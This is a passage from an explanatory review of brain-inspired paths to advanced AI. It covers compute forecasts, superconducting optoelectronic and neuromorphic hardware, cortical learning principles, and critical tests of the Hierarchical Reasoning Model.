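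Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He expected the developers of human-level AI to use methods that did not exist when the forecast was made, and those methods could change the requirement by many factors of ten. He also thought earlier forecasts of this kind, including Moravec's, had a bad record.

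Defenders replied that Cotra had allowed for better methods by assuming that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report was most useful as a rough upper limit on how long AI would take. If someone discovers a much better method, transformative AI will arrive sooner than the calculation suggests. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the case for the median date more than the claim that AI could arrive this century. But the upper limit holds only if scaling up known methods would eventually work, and the brain comparison cannot establish that.

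The lifetime comparison now looks weak as a threshold. Google trained PaLM, a language model released in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the figure for a human life. PaLM wrote fluently but could not do most human jobs. Later models trained with more computation are much more capable, so Cotra was right that training computation is worth tracking. But forecasters can now measure directly how the capability of AI systems grows with training computation, so they have less need for comparisons with the brain.

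## Optoelectronic and neuromorphic hardware

An ordinary computer running a large brain model needs most of its chips to store the synapses, and it needs fast links to pass spikes between chips. Some engineers want to reduce both requirements by building circuits that work more like neurons. The most ambitious proposal comes from Jeffrey Shainline, who developed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. In *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020), he argued that electrons suit computation and light suits communication, and that hardware for general intelligence needs both.

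### Why wires struggle with thousands of connections

Electrons interact strongly, so one electrical signal can easily switch another on or off. Photons hardly interact with each other, which makes them hard to compute with but lets many light signals share a path without interfering.

Shainline puts communication at the centre of his design because the parts of a brain do specialised work and have to pool their results quickly. In a network wired at random, a unit with k connections can reach about k² others in two steps. Linking any two of N units in two steps therefore takes roughly

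k ≈ √N

connections per unit, or 1,000 for a million units and 10,000 for 100 million. Shainline points out that the human hippocampus has nearly 100 million neurons, each with 10,000 or more connections. The match is suggestive, but he doesn't show that intelligence requires two-step paths. If three steps were acceptable, 100 million units would need only about 460 connections each.

Electrical wiring is poorly suited to such numbers because a wire and the inputs of all the devices attached to it store charge, which the sender has to supply before the voltage at the far end changes. Driving a thousand receivers takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as driving one, and either more time or a much larger transistor. Chip designers therefore let each device drive only a few others and send longer-range signals over a shared network, where switches forward small packets of data to their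 addresses. This works well when traffic is light, but packets have to queue when many neurons fire at once, so adding neurons and synapses lowers the rate at which each neuron can fire.

Light travels through a waveguide, a transparent strip on the chip, without having to charge it electrically. A pulse still needs more photons to reach more destinations, since it must contain enough for all of them and some get lost on the way. But each neuron can have its own path to thousands of others, so no signal has to wait for another.

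Waveguides take up much more room than wires. Shainline estimates the number of neurons that fit on a round silicon wafer of radius r as

N = 2√2 · r² · (p / wk)²

where p is the number of layers of waveguides, w the spacing between them, and k the connections per neuron. A standard wafer (r = 150 millimetres) with six layers, a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and 1,000 connections per neuron holds about one million neurons. Doubling the connections cuts that to a quarter.

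He compares this with a design for an electronic wafer that would hold 250 million neurons. Its shared network would limit each neuron to 10 spikes per second, while the optical neurons could fire up to 20 million times per second. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, the optical wafer could deliver up to 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second, 8,000 times as many as the electronic one. This advantage comes entirely from the optical neurons' speed. Real neurons fire about once a second on average, so on these figures the electronic wafer would be the better choice for an emulation that only has to run as fast as a living brain.

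### From one photon to the next

Shainline's design is a superconducting optoelectronic network. Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. A signal passes through a neuron in six steps:

1. A photon hits a detector, a very thin superconducting wire carrying a current. The photon briefly makes the wire resistive, which diverts the current.
2. The diverted current flows into a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors. Above a critical current, the junction releases a rapid series of identical magnetic pulses called fluxons.
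3. Each fluxon adds a small, fixed amount of current to a superconducting loop. The number of fluxons per photon sets the strength of the synapse.
4. A small resistance in the loop lets the stored current leak away, so the effect of old signals fades.
5. Further circuits combine the currents from many synapses. If the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires.
6. An amplifier raises the tiny superconducting voltage enough to switch on a light source, which sends photons through waveguides to other neurons.

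The current I in the loop follows

dI/dt = I₁·R(t) − I/τ

where I₁ is the current that one fluxon adds, R(t) the rate at which fluxons arrive, and τ the time over which the current decays. This has the same form as the equation for a leaky point neuron, except that here the circuit itself behaves this way and no processor has to calculate the result.

Khan, Primavera and colleagues built the synapse, which covers the first four steps, and a circuit to read out the stored current (*Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, 2022). Their chip was the first to combine these detectors with Josephson junctions. The synapses responded to more than 10 million light pulses per second. The signal decayed in about 270 nanoseconds in some synapses and about 6 milliseconds in others, and changing the strength setting altered the response at least 28-fold. Each event used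 about 33 attojoules (33 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), or a thousand times more with an allowance for cooling.

The experiment tested single synapses, not a network. The researchers cooled the chip separately for each synapse they measured, supplied the light from an external laser, and set the synaptic strength with an external current. They made no effort to save space, and each synapse covered 0.32 to 0.52 square millimetres. Earlier analysis suggested that a mature version could fit into 0.0009 square millimetres.

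### Light sources and cooling

Shainline and two NIST colleagues, Bryce Primavera and Jeff Chiles, later reviewed the state of the components in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025). They wrote that nobody had yet combined semiconductors, superconductors and optical circuits on one chip in a way that used the strengths of all three.

| Part | Demonstrated | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | single synapses, later with their own memory cells | about a billion on one wafer |
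| Light source | a silicon LED linked to a detector on the same chip | an LED about 2,000 times more efficient |
| Amplifier | switched on an LED on a separate chip | amplifier and LED together |
| Waveguides | two layers joining ten inputs to ten outputs | thousands of connections per neuron |

The light source is the weakest part. In the first on-chip link, only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the energy put into the LED reached the detector as usable light, and Shainline wants a fraction of about 10⁻³ for large systems. "Single-photon" communication also takes more than one photon per synapse, because the number of photons in a pulse varies randomly. A pulse that averages one photon contains none about 37% of the time (e⁻¹), and Khan and colleagues suggest an average of seven photons per synapse.

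In his 2020 article, Shainline estimated what a machine with 10 billion neurons, roughly as many as the human cortex has, would require. It would take up 10,000 wafers, fit in a cube two metres wide, and run 30,000 times faster than a brain. The devices would use 10 kilowatts, and cooling would multiply that by a thousand, to 10 megawatts. But he assumed an LED efficiency of 10⁻⁴, 200 times better than the measured one. If the LEDs account for most of the power, the machine would need about 2 gigawatts at the measured efficiency, as much as two large power stations produce.

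Cooling seems less of an obstacle. The circuits should eventually work at about 4 kelvins (−269 °C), the temperature of liquid helium, although Khan and colleagues ran theirs below one kelvin. Shainline argues that the energy saved on light makes up for the energy spent on refrigeration, because a detector at room temperature would need several thousand photons to register a signal. He later estimated that a refrigerator for a system with 10 trillion adjustable values, which nobody has built yet, would cost about $6 million, a fifth of the equipment cost. Such refrigerators are already on sale.

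The 2025 review also claims a 400-fold energy saving over a GPU, the graphics chip that runs most AI. It estimates that one 8-bit multiplication and one act of communication together use about 10⁻¹³ joules, including cooling, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules on a GPU, nearly all of it for fetching a number from memory. But programmers arrange GPU calculations to use each fetched number in many multiplications. If each number were used a hundred times, the GPU would need about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per multiplication, and the advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

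### Great Sky

Shainline, Chiles, Primavera and Saeed Khan left NIST to turn the design into a product. Their company, Great Sky, in Boulder, Colorado, started in late 2024 and launched publicly in March 2026 with $14 million from investors. Jones (2026) reported in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* that the company planned to begin delivering chips later that year.

At its launch, Great Sky announced that its future supercomputers would have more neurons and synapses than the human brain and run a million times faster. The speed figure seems to come from comparing an artificial neuron that can signal 100 million times a second with a biological one that signals about a hundred times. In *The History of Great Sky*, Shainline (2025) went further and described brains with "trillions of neurons and quadrillions of synapses". The company has not yet built anything close to these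 goals.

Shainline (2026) reports in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* that the company had designed three wafers and sent them for manufacture within a year. The first classified small images at up to 10 million per second, and the second classified more than a million spoken words per minute. The third is reprogrammable and has 1,008 adjustable parameters, compared with about 6,200 synapses in the worm *C. elegans*. Shainline expects to reach 100 million parameters in roughly three years, an increase of about 100,000-fold, and eventually 40 billion on a single wafer.

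Great Sky's comparisons with existing hardware are hard to accept as they stand. Its *Intelligence requires its own hardware* lists a video speed of 60 million frames per second for the company's architecture and 30 for the best current AI hardware. But the models that analyse video on GPUs are much larger than any network the company has shown, and small networks are fast on ordinary chips too. The CMS experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, for example, runs small neural networks on conventional programmable chips to help filter 40 million collision events per second. A fair test would run the same network, at the same accuracy, on both kinds of hardware.

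No independent laboratory has published such a test. Business News This Week's *Great Sky's High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (October 2026) describes the nearest thing, a collaboration between the company, Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the DIII-D fusion facility on a chip for controlling fusion reactors. The chip kept up with recorded reactor data at a million samples per second, looking for anomalies and signs that the hot gas was about to become unstable. It also processed simulated data. The laboratories were partners in the project, so this was not an independent test, and the announcement gives no accuracy figures or comparison with a conventional chip.

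Full integration has not yet been achieved. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* describes a December 2026 agreement between Great Sky and imec, a large Belgian semiconductor research centre that also invested in the company. They will develop proof-of-concept chips that join superconducting circuits to standard transistors. Shainline (2021) had estimated in a funding proposal, *A Focused Research Organization for Superconducting Optoelectronic Intelligence*, that a competitive product would take five years. Other published work on superconducting neurons is also at an early stage. For example, *Neuromorphic signal processing with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026) describes recognising handwritten digits with three such neurons.

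### Neuromorphic chips at room temperature

Engineers have built much larger brain-like machines from ordinary silicon. A conventional processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and spends much of its energy fetching it. A neuromorphic chip is divided into many small cores, each with its own memory for the state of its neurons and the strengths of their synapses. When a neuron crosses its threshold, its core sends a spike as a short packet containing little more than the neuron's address. The receiving cores look up which of their neurons the sending neuron connects to and update only those.

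A core that receives no spikes does almost no work, so energy use depends on activity. If a tenth of the units are active and each has a tenth of the possible connections, the chip does about 1% of the work of a fully active, fully connected network. The saving disappears when most units are active, and sending packets then uses extra energy. These chips still rely on the shared networks that Shainline wants to replace.

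| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 |
| SpiNNaker2 (Dresden) | about 35,000 | at least 5 billion, by design | depends on the program | depends on the program |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University, 2025) | 960 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |

The neuron counts make these machines look closer to a brain than they are. Engineering estimates for a human brain are based on roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron, many times more than Hala Point or Darwin Monkey can provide at full size. Zhejiang University compared Darwin Monkey to a macaque brain, which has about 6 billion neurons. The university also reported simulating several animal brains, including those of a mouse and a macaque, but nobody has a synapse-level connectome for either.

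Intel installed its neuromorphic computer Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories. It uses at most 2,600 watts, and Intel measured more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. An H100 GPU performs just under 3 trillion by its specifications. But Intel tested Hala Point by feeding random noise into a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its units active, conditions that suit the machine well. In a more practical test in 2025, a team that included Intel researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Intel's chips. It ran up to three times faster than comparable models on a small GPU and used half the energy.

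SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 ordinary processor cores, so programmers can change the neuron model in software. Researchers in Dresden and elsewhere ran a small language model on one chip and matched the performance of an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before today's language models. The efficiency gains are real, but the tasks are far from the frontier of AI.

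Such machines could help with emulation by keeping memory beside the processors. Holding a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300 Hala Points, using up to 3.5 megawatts. The roughly 40,000 H100s that could store a detailed model would use about 28 megawatts. But Hala Point reaches its maximum synapse count only by storing far less about each synapse than the 16 bytes assumed for the GPUs, so the power advantage might disappear in a detailed model.

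### From brain-like hardware to brain-like intelligence

Even a machine with 10 billion artificial neurons would need wiring and a learning rule. Shainline ends his 2020 article by acknowledging that better hardware will not produce general intelligence "without further theoretical insights". In 2025, he, Primavera and Chiles wrote that no breakthrough had yet made spiking hardware ready to replace deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that underlies current AI.

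Shainline's hardware might be awkward to use if the wiring came from a connectome. A program can change the strength of an optical synapse, but it can't add a waveguide after manufacture, so each new brain might need new wafers or a large supply of spare connections. On SpiNNaker2, loading a different brain would mean loading a different table of addresses. Electronic chips are easier to rewire because their connections run over a shared network, although sharing the network also makes them slower.

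Brain-like hardware can also run AI that draws little on recent brain research. Great Sky advertises a cost of $0.01 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce), compared with $3 on today's best hardware. Intel's efficiency figure came from a conventional type of network, and Zhejiang University ran a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on Darwin Monkey. If these machines become cheap, developers of ordinary AI will be able to buy them too.

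The same is true of optical links, and ordinary AI already benefits from them. Google has used optical switches since 2020 to connect thousands of its AI chips. *NLM Photonics adds key investors* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Seattle start-up that raised $13 million for materials that put data from silicon chips onto a beam of light with less power. Mark Wade, one of Great Sky's directors, runs Ayar Labs, which makes optical links for conventional processors. These links need no superconductors or artificial neurons, so they can spread through AI data centres long before anyone finishes an optoelectronic brain. Progress in optics therefore supports the premise that hardware will be affordable, but not that a brain-derived route will arrive first.

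Advocates reply that hardware influences which algorithms people discover. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this "the hardware lottery" in 2020, arguing that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines. Shainline similarly complains that GPUs favor algorithms that stay within their limits. Backpropagation is a good precedent, since it became far more useful once researchers could run it on graphics chips. But it had already worked on smaller problems, such as reading handwritten digits on cheques, before faster hardware let people scale it up. Spiking networks don't yet have a method with a comparable record.

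Speed might help researchers find a useful learning rule. The team's proposed first "cortex on a chip" would have only 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, which an ordinary computer can simulate. But some learning rules may prove useful only after long experience, and a network running at 30,000 times the speed of a brain could go through 20 years of experience in under six hours. It would have to learn in a simulated world that ran equally fast, and researchers would still need to supply the rules to try.

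## Taking the brain's learning principles without copying it

Bostrom's 1998 forecast assumed that brains use only a few learning rules and that the cortex, the folded outer layer where most perception and thinking takes place, starts out much the same throughout. If so, engineers need a short list of principles instead of a map of 86 billion neurons, and a modest amount of neuroscience could be enough to find them.

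### One cortex for many jobs

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Bostrom cited several experiments that support this view. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to visual features. In a follow-up in 2000, ferrets were shown flashes that only the rewired side of the brain could detect, and they responded as they did to other light, not as they did to sound. Their vision through the rewired cortex was less sharp than through a normal visual cortex.

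People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. A brain scan can show only that the area is active during reading, so Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted it with magnetic pulses while people read by touch. Blind readers made more mistakes, but sighted people doing a similar task did not. In 2000, doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who had been a skilled Braille reader but lost the ability after strokes damaged her visual cortex.

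Bostrom added that the layers and circuits of the cortex look alike across areas and even across species. He also argued that humans became much cleverer than other apes too quickly for evolution to have built many new specialised circuits. He thought a few changes to basic settings were more likely.

The size of the genome gives a further argument. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses would need

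1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is a million times more than the genome can hold, so genes can't specify the wiring synapse by synapse and can only contain rules for growing a brain. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019, stressed how much animals can do without learning. Foals walk within hours of birth and spiders spin webs, so compact rules must be able to build useful circuits. The genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits also amount to 750 megabytes, which would be a very long computer program.

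### Inborn structure and drives

Bostrom acknowledged some exceptions. No other region takes over when a person loses the hippocampus. Whales have larger cortices than people but no abstract language, and he suggested they may lack a drive to learn about abstract relationships. The cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. In primates, the main visual area has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas.

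In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that the famous cases of rewiring show brain regions using abilities they already had, not acquiring new ones. For example, the visual cortex may be good at processing fine spatial patterns whether they come from the eyes or the fingertips. This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything. It is a weaker objection to Mountcastle's proposal, which, like their argument, holds that an area keeps its basic operation when its input changes.

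Drives are a bigger problem for the short list of principles. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the physicist Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and starts with no useful knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely ready-made and supplies rewards such as relief from hunger or the pleasure of company. An engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would still have to decide what to reward.

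It is hard to see how genes could attach a reward or a fear to a concept the brain has yet to learn. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem uses crude detectors, and the learning subsystem learns to predict when they will fire. Suppose an inborn circuit triggers a flinch when something small scuttles nearby. Part of the cortex learns which of its own patterns of activity come before the flinch. Those patterns soon include the concept of a spider, so hearing that one is on your back frightens you before you feel or see anything.

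Adam Marblestone, who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, argued in a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what brains learn to optimise, and that much of the brain's evolved knowledge may lie in those objectives. One piece of evidence is a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, which found about 5,300 types of cell. Much of the variety was in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, as one would expect if those regions contain many purpose-built circuits. But they also control temperature, breathing and hormones, so the count doesn't show how many of the circuits guide learning.

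How much neuroscience this route requires depends on whether inborn drives only give people their goals or also make them intelligent. A machine that designs chips doesn't need hunger, but it might need something like curiosity if that is what makes children learn so much from so little.

### Convolutional networks

The usual examples of neuroscience helping AI are convolutional networks, which process images, and reinforcement learning. *The Computational Lens* (2023) traces the first to the primate visual system and the second to research on animal learning.

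David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They found "simple" cells that responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of units modeled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

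A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. If every row of a 3 × 3 filter is (−1, 0, 1), a patch of even brightness gives zero. A patch with a vertical edge, whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), gives 3. The next layer can keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the result barely changes if the edge moves slightly. Later layers combine edges into shapes.

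Connecting every pixel of a 1,000 × 1,000 image to each of a million units would take 10¹² weights, while one filter uses the same nine weights at every position in the image.

Convolutional networks take their arrangement of layers from the brain, but engineers added the reuse of weights across an image. The brain has no known way to copy a synapse's strength to another part of the cortex, so each neuron has to learn its own. The networks later helped researchers model the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' higher visual areas. Since 2020, networks without the built-in convolutional structure have matched convolutional ones when given enough training images, so the structure borrowed from biology reduced the data needed but was not essential.

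### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Psychologists studying animals had concluded by the early 1970s that learning depends on surprise. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm that learns from each moment to the next, and Sutton published a general version, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. The program keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect in each situation. After each step it calculates a prediction error δ:

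δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program then adds a small fraction of δ to V(now). It can therefore learn before the game ends.

Suppose a monkey sees a light at unpredictable times and then gets juice worth 1, with a discount factor γ of 1. At first it expects nothing, so the prediction error δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the light has a value of 1. When the light appears, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and when the expected juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1.

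Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst at the first juice, later fired at the light instead, and fell quiet when expected juice did not arrive. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the comparison with temporal-difference learning, a computing algorithm that grew out of an idea from psychology and now helped explain the brain. Gerald Tesauro had already used the algorithm to train a backgammon program that played at close to championship level.

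Something similar happened two decades later. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, improved reinforcement learning by having programs predict the range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that some dopamine neurons in mice signal higher reward predictions than others, in a way that could represent such a range.

### How much credit neuroscience deserves

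Backpropagation is hard to find in a brain. The method works out each connection's share of an error by sending corrections backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards. Chemical synapses carry signals mainly one way, and nobody knows how a brain would keep a matching set of strengths for the backward signals. The method comes from calculus, although David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make it popular in 1986, were interested in modelling the mind.

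The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies current language models, has even less to do with biology. For each token the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens and uses the matches to take a weighted average of their values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. This lets a word draw directly on any earlier word. Graphics chips can process all the words of a training text at once, which was a major attraction of the design. The name "attention" comes from psychology, but the method came from work on machine translation. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers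 as unlike the brain because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

Demis Hassabis and colleagues made the best-known case for using neuroscience in AI research in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and can also support existing ones, since a method the brain also uses is probably worth pursuing. For example, they compared DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program, which stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, to the hippocampus replaying recent experiences.

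*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador et al., 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. It proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one, for example by building dams as a beaver does. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) says that breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part" made advances in deep learning possible.

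Samuel Gershman disputes this history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He finds that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Some advocates concede part of this. *The hardware is the software* (2023) holds that AI has benefited greatly from neuroscience but allows that AI researchers may have reinvented some of the ideas. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues call for closer ties because the two fields have been "only loosely inter-connected" in recent years.

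Gershman's account fits the examples better. AI's clearest borrowing from the brain is an arrangement of layers that Hubel and Wiesel found with single electrodes over sixty years ago. The algorithm that explains dopamine recordings did not come from them, because it already existed. It is encouraging that such findings cost little and required no connectome. But few major methods in current AI came from recent, detailed brain research, so the record gives little reason to expect that more detail will speed up AI.

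### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a brain-inspired design works because of the brain. In June 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small network based on the brain's slow and fast levels of processing. A fast module works on details and a slow module plans:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

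z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the states of the fast and slow modules. The network reads its answer from z_H. It can then repeat the whole process up to a set number of times to improve the answer.

With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule to apply to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. (General-purpose models have since overtaken both. By July 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had verified 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.)

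Wang and colleagues also compared their network with the mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation in one direction. Activity that varies equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10. Before training on Sudoku, the slow and fast modules both had ratios of about 41. After training, the slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast module's about 30. In mice, higher areas of the cortex also have higher ratios than sensory areas. Wang and colleagues called the two gaps a close match, although the model's was threefold and the mouse's 2.25-fold. They acknowledged that the evidence was correlational.

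ARC Prize tested the network on hidden puzzles and then removed or replaced its parts one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the network scored 32% on the hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of the original network's score. The transformer also used less computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

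Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Wang and colleagues had linked this loop to the brain's feedback connections, but ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also refines its answer in a loop.

Much of the score came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles, though not on their answers. Training on those examples alone, without the 560 other puzzles in the original training set, still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. When it answers, the network receives only the new grid and an ID number for the puzzle, without the examples. It must already have learned what rule the number stands for, so it can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training. o3-mini had to work out each rule from examples in its prompt, so the two scores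 measure rather different abilities.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then dropped the biological reasoning altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network in place of two, and treats z_H as the current answer and z_L as working notes. With 7 million parameters, the model reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The work won the top paper award described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

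One of her tests on hard Sudoku puzzles is especially awkward for the brain-inspired account. Wang and colleagues trained their network by sending corrections through only the last update of each module, and defended this shortcut as more biologically plausible than full backpropagation. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 56.5% of the puzzles with the shortcut and 87.4% with backpropagation through a full cycle of updates.

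| Part of the design | Suggested link to the brain | Result of testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast modules | levels of cortex working at different speeds | an ordinary transformer came within about 5 points |
| Repeated improvement | feedback connections | two rounds beat one by 13 points |
| Corrections through the last updates only | local learning in the cortex | full backpropagation did 31 points better on Sudoku |

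Different speeds may still be useful. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model fell to 71.9% on Sudoku when she gave it a single state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, also used one state, but made some of its numbers change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. Their version beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points. They attribute the gain to the different speeds stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles, an explanation that doesn't depend on having a planner and a worker.

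The two modules also don't perform the roles their designers gave them. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) disabled or swapped each module's state during a run. They found that the slow module held most of the developing solution in Sudoku, while in mazes the fast module held most of the developing path and the slow one mattered mainly at the end.

### What current AI may lack

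Advocates of this route now point mostly to what brains do better than AI. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists flexibility and efficiency with data and energy. Children, for example, learn to speak from far less language than a model needs. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, about one hundred-thousandth as many.

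This comparison exaggerates the gap, because children also see, touch and act. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send about two million bytes per second to the brain:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at four bytes per token, or half as much. Vision can't account for most of the difference in language between children and models, because blind children also learn to speak well. Language models also learn far more facts than any child, and no one knows how much text they would need to learn only what a child knows.

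Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A general-purpose learner can therefore pick up some words from such data without special inborn knowledge. But the network did not learn to hold a conversation, which the child would soon be able to do.

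Brains also keep learning without losing most of what they knew. When a conventional network trains on a second task, it changes weights that the first task needed, and its performance on the first can collapse. A theory from 1995 holds that people avoid this by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus, which then replays them to the slower-learning cortex mixed with older ones. DeepMind took a different hint from the brain in 2017, when it proposed making important weights harder to change. While learning a new task, the network minimises

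L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. This method reduced forgetting on a series of Atari games, but it uses up the network's freedom to change as tasks accumulate. Most language models still keep their weights fixed while people use them.

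Investors are funding research on these gaps. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that launched in January 2026 with $180 million, aims to train capable models on much less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that better learning methods exist, but they don't plan to copy it. That proof is sound, but either neuroscientists or AI researchers could find the methods first. A laboratory could find them by trial and error on GPUs, without using neuroscience research.

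### Digital twins trained on recordings

Another way to learn from the brain is to train a network to imitate its activity. Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford University builds "digital twins" of the mouse visual cortex. In a study published in 2025, the group and its collaborators recorded neurons in eight mice for a total of about 900 minutes while the mice watched action films. They trained a deep network to predict the activity from the video and the mouse's movements. They could then adapt the network to a new mouse using a short recording from that animal. The network also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots.

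Like the models that forecast a zebrafish's brain activity, these twins are simulations, not emulations. The network calculates each neuron's activity from the video through layers of artificial units that don't correspond to cells in the mouse, and the modelled neurons don't influence one another through synapses. The network's weights are also fixed, whereas a real mouse learns. Still, the study found that the network's description of a neuron helped predict its cell type and connections, so a good simulation can contain clues about mechanism.

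Digital twins of human brains rely on much coarser data. The Brighter Side's *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, fitted to brain scans that track neural activity indirectly. Each model has 90 regions containing groups of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so it tries to represent what causes the activity. But each region stands for more than a hundred million neurons on average, and several combinations of settings could produce the same scan. As an independent check, the researchers compared the settings with the volume of grey matter in each region and found an average correlation of 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

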